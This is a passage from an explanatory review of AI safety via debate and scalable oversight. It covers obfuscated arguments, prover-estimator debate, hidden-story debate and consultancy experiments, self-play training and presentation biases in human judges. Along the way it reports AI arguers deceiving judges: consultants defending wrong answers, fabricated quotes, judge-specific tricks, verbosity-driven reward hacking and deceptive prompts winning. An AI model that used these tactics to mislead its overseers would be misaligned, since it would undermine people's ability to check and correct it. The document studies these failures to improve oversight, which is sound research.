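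Scepticism doesn't always help, though. If the question is whether the number of faulty bolts is odd, the judge stays at 50% until she has seen every bolt. If the two debaters together can't show her every bolt, she can't infer anything from either one's silence. When faults are rare, she becomes confident too early and reverses her opinion each time a debater reveals another fault. A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's turns. If he mentions that the bridge inspector's licence had expired, the honest debater has to use a turn to show that the inspector had renewed it. If objections take one turn to raise and several to answer, the honest debater may never reach the main evidence.

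Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for such failures by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If that changes the outcome much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Debates do better when each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer, as when somebody weighs the good and bad points of a car. The judge's belief can then be written in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and each debater does best by using the strongest facts on their own side. Suppose that ten facts support a claim, each worth 1, that two facts count against it, each worth 3, and that the judge starts at 50%. All the evidence together gives 10 − 6 = 4, or a 98% probability that the claim is true. What the judge believes depends on the length of the debate:

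| Facts each debater can reveal | Log-odds after the debate | Judge's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2% |
| 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 12% |
| 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 98% |

The wrong side wins the short debates because its evidence is concentrated in two strong facts. If the better-supported side had the concentrated evidence, short debates would exaggerate its case instead. In general, the judge's error in log-odds equals the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides didn't have time to present.

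It helped Bob that Alice had to make a broad claim and then defend it in more and more detail. Feature debates leave this out, because debaters can only reveal single facts. Kovařík and Carey themselves think that broad claims, and the commitments they create, are probably critical to the success of debate.

### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob also needed to see which half of Alice's count was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that an honest debater often can't tell which part of an opponent's argument is wrong. The researchers ran debates between people, largely about physics problems, and changed the rules whenever they found a trick that let false answers win. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later claimed to have meant whatever was convenient. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a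 copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later exchanges.

They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, false arguments made of many plausible steps whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can find. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but because only a few of the steps are false, the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about it would go. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these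 claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. He guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides it further, and they end at a tiny range that almost certainly contains no factor. The judge checks that range and finds that the dishonest debater was right about it.

This example might not fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. Barnes and Christiano worry more about physics, where they could find no such difference to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. In the strategy they describe, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many repetitions, the debater has almost certainly assumed something false that supports the answer,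 without needing to know what it is.

Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, and a judge accepts any argument in which she finds no flaw. If she checks one step at random, she accepts true arguments 100% of the time and this one 99.9% of the time, so true arguments have an advantage of 0.1 percentage points. Checking 100 steps raises the advantage to 10 points. She could distrust all long arguments, but honest ones may be long too. Even if she is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, she should be only 37% sure that all of them are right.

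An honest expert may not have a shorter argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step, because part of what they know comes from experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar problem for AI systems, where a computation that is short for the system may be far too long to write out in steps a person can check.

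It is hard to say how often obfuscation would work in practice. Barnes and Christiano published worked examples, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string, but no success rate. Michael and colleagues, whose debates were about short stories, left the question to future studies with harder material.

### Letting the honest side be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to obfuscation by changing what the honest opponent has to do. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. In their *prover-estimator debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

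1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how probable a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They then debate that subclaim in the same way.
5. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the remaining small claim is true.

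Alice takes points from Bob when his probabilities at one level conflict with those at the next, or with the judge's decision, provided she correctly predicted the direction of his error.

Suppose that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob assigns a 90% probability to each being true and zero to all ten being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1 point. She earns very little because she can't find the flaw either.

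Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average payoff. If she can give an honest argument that meets certain conditions, then on nearly every question she can secure

payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(*d*+1)

however much computing power Bob has. And for any strategy she adopts, honest or not, some Bob with moderately more computing power than she has can hold her to

payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

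Here *d* is the number of levels below the original question, ρ (rho) measures how fragile Alice's argument is, and η (eta) is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice averages a payoff of at least 1/16, while an Alice who is right half the time gets at most 1/32 plus the margin. Training on these payoffs would therefore favor correct answers.

An honest Alice must be able to answer every subquestion that her argument raises. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with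 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because it can be certain that one step is wrong even when each has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

Bob can defeat a correct but fragile argument by doubting every step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because false answers lose whether or not the arguments for them are stable. The protocol therefore favors true claims with broad support, such as those backed by many separate studies, but not every true claim. For mathematical claims, the researchers suggest using proofs that a computer can check.

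The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce one. The procedure it uses to construct him needs the true answers along the way, so nobody could run it in practice. The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers found and fixed the error.

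Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not tested the protocol on people or language models. Their theorem also defines the human judge's decisions at the last level as correct. If people consistently get some of those small questions wrong, the protocol will reward a false answer that follows from their mistakes.

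## Debate when the arguers hold evidence the judge cannot see

Much of the experimental evidence for a truth advantage in debate comes from arguments about science fiction stories. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading test whose stories run to about 5,000 words. Only the debaters can read the story, and software verifies their quotes. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge doesn't help the judge. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

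Earlier experiments with the same test had found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers argued for a right and a wrong answer and picked passages to support each. Online workers then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. The passages helped them, but adding the arguments gave no further gain. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed more time. With a weak incentive to abstain, judges who read both rounds were right 72.2% of the time and those who saw only the passages were right 74.8% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

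Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who can skim a story have little reason to pay attention to the debaters, so they hid the story completely. They also let the judge ask questions and decide how long the debate ran.

### Skilled human debaters

Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. That is a truth advantage of 68 percentage points in debate and, if consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, about 48 in consultancy. The best possible score was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were debatable or wrong.

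Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, even though judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates. Consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average and revealed 5.8% of the story, while debates lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5%.

The judges' scores make consultancy look even worse. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the consultancy average by at most about 0.2 points, so without it these judges would still have done no better than someone who answered 50% without hearing the consultant. The consultancy judges were right three-quarters of the time, but some of their mistakes must have been very confident, which the rule penalizes heavily.

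Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2023, as the arguer. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges accepted 13% of its false claims and 74% of its true ones, a truth advantage of 61 points, larger than the human consultants'. GPT-4 also argued poorly for right answers, and it often repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had appeared before, compared with 3% in human debates.

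Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. This suggests that an arguer's skill helps judges find the truth when there is an opponent and hinders them otherwise, but the evidence is weak. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers introduced the consultancies and the GPT-4 sessions months after the first human debates, with a partly different group of people.

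Michael and colleagues also read about 25 debates and 25 consultancies that judges got wrong. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. They expected better arguers to make these debate errors rarer and the consultancy errors more common. But better arguers would also lie better in debates, and missed opportunities to lie are hard to count because someone would have to think of a stronger lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

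### Language models before human judges

Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with language models as the arguers. For the main comparison, they used GPT-4-Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and kept the best of its 16 drafts for each turn.

A consultant could write 300 words a round, twice as many as each debater, so both procedures gave the judge at most 900 words of argument. The limits also stopped debaters from winning just by writing more. In a separate tournament, a model judge gave higher ratings to debaters who wrote longer arguments, even when the arguments were worse.

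The researchers recruited 30 human judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after training and a test. They selected judges based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They ignored how often the judges were right because they wanted a procedure that works when nobody has the answers. Even so, the 21 were probably more careful than average. In the final phase, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

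| | Human accuracy | Human truth advantage | Model accuracy | Model truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 20 points | 48% | −4 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 56 points | 54% | 8 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76 points | 76% | 52 points |

The 60% for unaided humans comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the gains over it are approximate. People who read the whole story had scored 89% on a somewhat harder set of questions, and a model judge with the story scored 92.5%. Human judges of debates came close to the readers' accuracy after seeing only a few hundred words about the story, while model judges fell well short of it. Consultancy barely improved the model judges' accuracy because they tended to accept whatever the consultant told them.

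Letting human judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy in debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge with a specific doubt could have directed the debaters to it. The result also weakens one explanation of why Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed, which is that the judge could ask questions. Hiding the story from the judge may have mattered more.

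Judges were more likely to be right when they were more confident. In the debates without questions, 65% of judgments had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of those were right. Combining up to six judges' answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. It isn't clear whether the extra votes corrected judges' mistakes or made up for debates in which the honest side had argued badly.

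Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to prove with quotes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the contrary evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. When a consultant mentions no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or has none.

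### Why persuasiveness helps in debate and hurts in consultancy

The experiment's best-known result comes from Khan and colleagues' comparison of the 20 debaters in their tournament, which ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo with no optimisation to GPT-4-Turbo with heavy selection among drafts. Debaters generally had higher Elo ratings when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and this gap was wider for debaters who were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the judge was also more accurate if the model was more persuasive. The model that chose among the drafts did not have the story, and it selected for what it predicted the judge would like, not for truth.

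The pattern held whether the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the stronger judges were more accurate throughout. It was weaker when the model that selected the arguments rated them differently from the judge.

In consultancy, by contrast, the consultants won more often when they had more drafts to choose from, but their win rate rose faster when they defended wrong answers, so the model judge's accuracy fell.

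Khan and colleagues suggest that this comes from the models' earlier training. RLHF had already made them good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so optimisation had more room to improve the incorrect arguments, and a consultant choosing among many drafts could find a deceptive one. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the debaters had the same training and also defended wrong answers, yet optimisation widened the correct side's advantage. The difference is probably that debaters face an opponent, which makes it risky to use a draft that works by leaving out a passage the opponent can quote.

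Part of the decline in consultancy is also arithmetic. Let *w* be the share of consultancies that the consultant wins, with right and wrong assignments counted equally, so that *w* is the average of the acceptance rates *t* and *f*. Since *t* can't exceed 100%, *f* must be at least 2*w* − 1, and

accuracy = (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2 ≤ 1.5 − *w*

If a consultant wins 75% of the time, the judge can be at most 75% accurate. At a 90% win rate, the limit falls to 60%, and if the consultant always wins, the judge is right exactly 50% of the time. Debate between two copies of a model has no such limit, because exactly one copy wins each debate, however persuasive both are.

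Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the model judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who agrees that often can be at most 60% accurate. The downward slope is therefore partly due to the judge's gullibility, and might not appear with a more sceptical judge.

There is less evidence about either slope with human judges. Khan and colleagues gave them two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both were less persuasive as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges' verdicts were less accurate after their debates. This agrees with the upward slope, but the questions were different and the comparison covers only three models.

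### Training debaters by self-play

Choosing the best of 16 drafts leaves the underlying model unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a model to win debates, which is closer to what developers would do in practice. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small open model from 2024.

They began with the judge. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so they trained it further on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. It then became more accurate, and its stated probabilities became more realistic. The debater learned as follows:

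1. The model debates a copy of itself about a story, with two speeches from each side.
2. On some turns it writes two alternative speeches for the same answer.
3. The debate continues separately from each alternative, and the judge states a probability at the end.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of speech that led to the higher probability for its side.

None of these steps uses the right answers. Before this training, the model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and afterwards it won 67%. The judge's accuracy on debates between copies of the model rose by 4 percentage points, which adds 8 points to the truth advantage. The gain is small but much too consistent to be chance.

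Consultants trained in a similar way went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time. Over this range of skill, more persuasive consultants had no clear effect on the accuracy of a judge who doesn't automatically agree with them. This differs from what Khan and colleagues found.

To find out which part of a debate helps the judge, Arnesen and colleagues also tested two procedures that fall between consultancy and debate. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

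| Procedure | Judge accuracy | What the judge gains over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases side by side |
| Debate | 77% | Replies, and arguers trained against an opponent |

Most of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate comes from the judge hearing both sides. The chance to reply accounts for two points at most, and the judge did just as well on debates with only one speech from each side, where nobody could reply. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that model judges did best after one or two rounds.

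This counts somewhat against the conjecture that debate works because lies are easier to refute than the truth. In these experiments, debaters arguing for the truth seem to have won mainly because the story contained better evidence for their side, and both sides showed the judge their best evidence. However, the debaters were not very good at refutation. Failure to answer the opponent contributed to about a quarter of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, so better debaters might benefit more from replying.

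Training also changed how the models argued. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this varied so much that the drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotations from the first. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been the judge in training, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

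### Later tests

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 date from late 2023 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Later work has mostly confirmed the basic result for hidden stories. Arnesen and colleagues note that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reached similar conclusions on reading comprehension but could not reproduce them on other kinds of task. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also summarize the field as showing clear gains over consultancy when the text is hidden and inconsistent gains when it isn't.

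Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, repeated the test of persuasiveness with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. They changed the model's instructions rather than the model itself. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as logic, authority, flattery and deception, and made the prompts compete in debates about QuALITY stories. In most families, they dropped the losing half after each round and had a model write variations on the winners. In one setting, the correlation between a prompt's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.89.

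That is a strong correlation, but it rests on ten questions. The researchers also deliberately kept one family of prompts inept, and including such bad debaters can produce a high correlation even if the correlation among good debaters is weak. In another run, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone.

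Later work using full reinforcement learning has made the need for word limits clearer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems with no hidden text. Critics soon won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers restricted them. Khan and colleagues set word limits before their debates began, so their experiment provides little evidence about what debaters would do without limits.

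### How much the verified quotes contribute

Khan and colleagues write that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is correct. They tested how much this matters by running debates and consultancies with GPT-4-Turbo as both arguer and judge. In one version the arguers could only quote, in another they could only argue in their own words, and in the third they could do both, as in the main experiment.

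In both debate and consultancy, the judge was less accurate when it had only arguments. Surprisingly, it was much more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. This test may understate the value of verification, because GPT-4-Turbo had been trained to be honest and probably fabricated less than a determined liar would have.

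Other findings support this. The passages that Parrish and colleagues gave their judges improved accuracy, but the arguments didn't. When surveyed, 81% of the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study said they relied mostly on quotes. In that study's tournament between models, stronger debaters used longer quotes and more verified ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to fabricate quotes. Model judges sometimes accepted quotes marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

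But verified quotes aren't enough by themselves. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human consultants filled 402 of every 500 available characters with new quotation, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, yet the consultants' judges were still less accurate than the debaters' judges. Elasky and colleagues similarly attribute debate's success in these experiments to the evidence it brings out from the passage. When a consultant defends the wrong answer, nobody has a reason to bring out that evidence.

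Michael and colleagues point out that some knowledge is hard to quote, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from thousands of examples. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about mathematics might use simulators as evidence and debates about physics might use experimental data. Debaters arguing over a scientific question could draw on the published literature, but that literature is far larger than a short story, and a judge can confirm that a sentence appears in a paper without learning whether the sentence is true.

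## Debate when everyone has the same evidence

When only the debaters can read the story they are debating, a debater who is right can often win by quoting a passage from it. When the judge has the same evidence as the debaters, a debater can still point out a mistake in a calculation or supply a fact the judge didn't know. But the judge then has to recognise the mistake or believe the fact without a verified quote to rely on.

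Shared evidence also makes the judge more accurate before she hears any arguments. A judge who sees a whole mathematics problem might solve it alone 80% of the time. If she is right 78% of the time after a debate, the true answer still beats the false one by 56 percentage points (78% to 22%), but the debate has made her slightly less accurate.

### Nine tasks with model judges

The broadest comparison is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which a Google DeepMind team published in July 2024. All the judges were language models. The team took 128 questions from each of nine tests and reduced each to one right and one wrong answer. In three tests, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others had no hidden material and covered school arithmetic, formal logic, common misconceptions, college subjects and graduate-level science. The ninth included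 images that everyone could see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides. The judges were another copy of it and three weaker models, all far behind the leading models of late 2026.

When the judges could not see the article, they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

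Without hidden articles, debate still beat consultancy, but its record against a judge answering alone was poor:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher, by a margin that barely passes the usual significance test |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

The researchers consider the two middle judges the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to learn from debaters that were copies of itself. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit from debate in a few tests without hidden text, where the judge and the debaters were the same model.

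Debate's win over consultancy is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, a judge who always hears both sides will naturally do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. They ran a small test with 100 school arithmetic problems in which only some of the arguers, and never the judge, had a calculator. Each arguer's score depended on how probable the judge thought the defended answer was. The researchers measured the advantage of truth as how much more an arguer scored for defending the true answer, so it was calculated from probabilities instead of verdicts. This advantage was largest in debate. In consultancy it was smaller than when the judge answered unaided, so talking to a consultant reduced it. A single one-sided argument, with no questions from the judge,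 reduced it less.

The Google DeepMind team also held a tournament and gave each debater separate Elo ratings for arguing right and wrong answers. All five debaters rated higher when arguing right answers, with or without a hidden article. However, the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, could answer many of the questions itself, so some of the true side's lead on questions with nothing hidden must come from what the judge already knew. Its verdicts on those questions also depended less on which debater was arguing.

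In an analysis of 24 debates that this judge got wrong, 12 were about formal logic and 12 were about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case. A refutation only helps a judge who can follow it, even if Irving and colleagues are right that refuting a lie is easier than lying. In half of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient reading.

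More rounds of debate didn't help, and asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or made it less accurate. The researchers suspect that developers train models heavily on answering questions and hardly at all on judging debates. If so, judges with practice might do better, as Arnesen and colleagues' trained judge did.

### When the arguer chooses a side

The same team then looked only at cases where the arguer happened to be defending the answer it would have given if asked directly. On text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time.

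In consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's preferred answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the truth advantage was roughly zero. In debate, judges accepted the model's preferred answer somewhat less often than in consultancy when it was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

This difference can be almost invisible in a judge's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 84 questions out of 100. A judge of consultancies who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, is correct on about 77 questions. A judge of debates who accepts 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones is correct on about 78. The truth advantage is zero in the consultancies and 25 points in the debates, but accuracy is nearly the same.

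Part of the problem in consultancy is that models make their mistakes on harder questions. When the team assigned answers regardless of difficulty, judges caught more of the wrong ones. So the zero describes what happens when the consultant and the judge find the same questions hard, which is likely in practice. It doesn't mean that a consultant argues equally well for truth and falsehood.

### Passing on what the debaters know

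In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used newer models and came closer to explaining when debate helps. In their experiment, one model proposed a solution and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. A program could check every solution.

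They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it never identifies an incorrect solution. The gains below are in units of 0.01 macro-F1.

| Task | Arguers | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
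|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | None |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | None |

In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right ones they accepted. The truth advantage therefore grew by about the same amount. Both procedures used the same problems, so their difficulty can't explain the change.

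The pairings succeeded when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could without hearing any arguments. In the two that failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The arguers were better than the judge at *solving* the problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough.

This is the expected result if debate passes on knowledge without creating any. If a judge alone is right about 70% of solutions and a critic is right about 85%, the judge gains 15 percentage points by adopting the critic's opinion. If instead both are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree and are right on 49% of solutions, agree and are wrong on 9%, and disagree on the remaining 42%. A judge who can't tell who is right when they disagree settles half of those cases correctly, so she is right on 49 + 21 = 70% of solutions,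 the same as without the critic.

An equally good critic could still help if the arguments made it easier to see who was right. If the judge settled three-quarters of the disagreements correctly, she would score about 80%. The original case for debate relies on something like this, because checking one disputed step should be easier than solving the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues found little sign that the arguments helped judges in this way. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critics', which suggests that the judges relied on the critics' knowledge and added little to it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed few verdicts and had no measurable effect on the scores.

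The judge's behavior may also have mattered. In the successful pairings, judges who reached correct verdicts had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In the failed pairings, judges did less checking when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but in only 16% to 31% in debate, where it tended to summarise each side's claims. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which was responsible, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

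A knowledgeable critic is also not always enough for a judge to find the right answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model then defended its answer before a much weaker model judge. Judges were right 49.2% of the time on average, about as often as by guessing. On the hardest set, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, they were right only 33% to 44% of the time.

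In most experiments, truth has an advantage because the debater arguing for the false answer would otherwise reject it. These debates removed that advantage, because the model with the false answer had reached it by its own reasoning. The questions had also already misled a strong model, and whatever misled it may have misled the judge too.

Judges did better, at 57.0%, when the two models wrote their cases separately and never replied to each other. Arnesen and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction with hidden stories. For a judge who can't follow the subject, replies may only add more claims she can't check. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have been right 65% of the time, so the judges did worse than this rule by weighing the arguments. Jiang and colleagues found, however, that debate worked better with stronger judges.

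The judges in all of these experiments were models, and people may do better. In debates on unfamiliar scientific topics, Carro and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker model judges gave mixed results. Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to win debates, which may also matter. Kenton and colleagues later trained debaters this way on mathematics problems.

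### Comparing truth with presentation

If truth wins only 57.6% of debates, its advantage is 15 percentage points, and other differences between the two sides could easily outweigh it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured one such difference with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two language models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both models had the same story and had to keep to its facts. The 369 judges, recruited online, saw only the debate, so they depended on the models for the facts of the case. Each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the culprit.

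In most of the debates, the researchers changed how one side presented its case, altering the true side half the time and the false side the other half. On average, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because the changes went to both sides equally often, they favored neither truth nor falsehood overall, but they made verdicts depend more on presentation, which was unrelated to who was guilty.

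The researchers tried four kinds of change. Each seemed to help the side that used it, but none had a statistically significant effect by itself, so the evidence is for the four taken together. The researchers had also screened the altered debates, keeping a version only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and moved none away, and otherwise writing a new one. Unscreened changes would probably have had a smaller effect, though an arguer trying to win would do some selecting too.

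The 8.6 points are on a different scale from a truth advantage. With the changes, a side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 58.6% of them, and its opponent would win 41.4%. Subtracting one win rate from the other, as is done for a truth advantage, gives the altered presentation an advantage of about 17 points.

It is also harder to move a judge who is nearly certain than one who is undecided. Liu and colleagues estimate that the changes multiplied a side's odds of winning by 1.44. The next table applies that figure to other debates with human judges, on the assumption that only the false side benefits:

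| Debates | Truth wins | Truth wins if the false side has the changes | Truth advantage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, language models arguing | 88% | 84% | 76 → 67 points |
| Hidden story, people arguing | 84% | 78% | 68 → 57 points |
| Nothing hidden, language models arguing | 57.6% | 49% | 15 → −3 points |

On these figures, a change of presentation would barely reduce the truth advantage in debates about hidden stories, but it would eliminate the much smaller advantage that Carro and colleagues measured. This is a reason to take a small truth advantage less seriously than a large one, even when both are real.

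The calculation can't predict the results of those other experiments, though, because it assumes that the effect carries over to different judges and subjects. Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges, who could rely on verified quotes. The detective-story judges had one short practice round, and the most confident were right less than half the time. The 30% of all detective-story judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it less often than the others did, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

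The study is even less informative about the size of the truth advantage in its own debates. Among the 72 people who judged unaltered debates, about 51% picked the real culprit, an advantage of roughly 3 points that could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also come from the stories themselves. There were only four stories, and the share of judges who picked the real culprit ranged from 29% to 72% among them.

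## A single arguer in conversation with the judge

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In the consultancies about hidden stories, the truth advantage with human judges was roughly 50 percentage points, but those judges could rely on verified quotes. In the experiments below, a single arguer, usually a language model, tried to persuade people about conspiracy theories, physics puzzles and trivia without such quotes. The truth advantage ranged from slightly below zero to more than 30 points.

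### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

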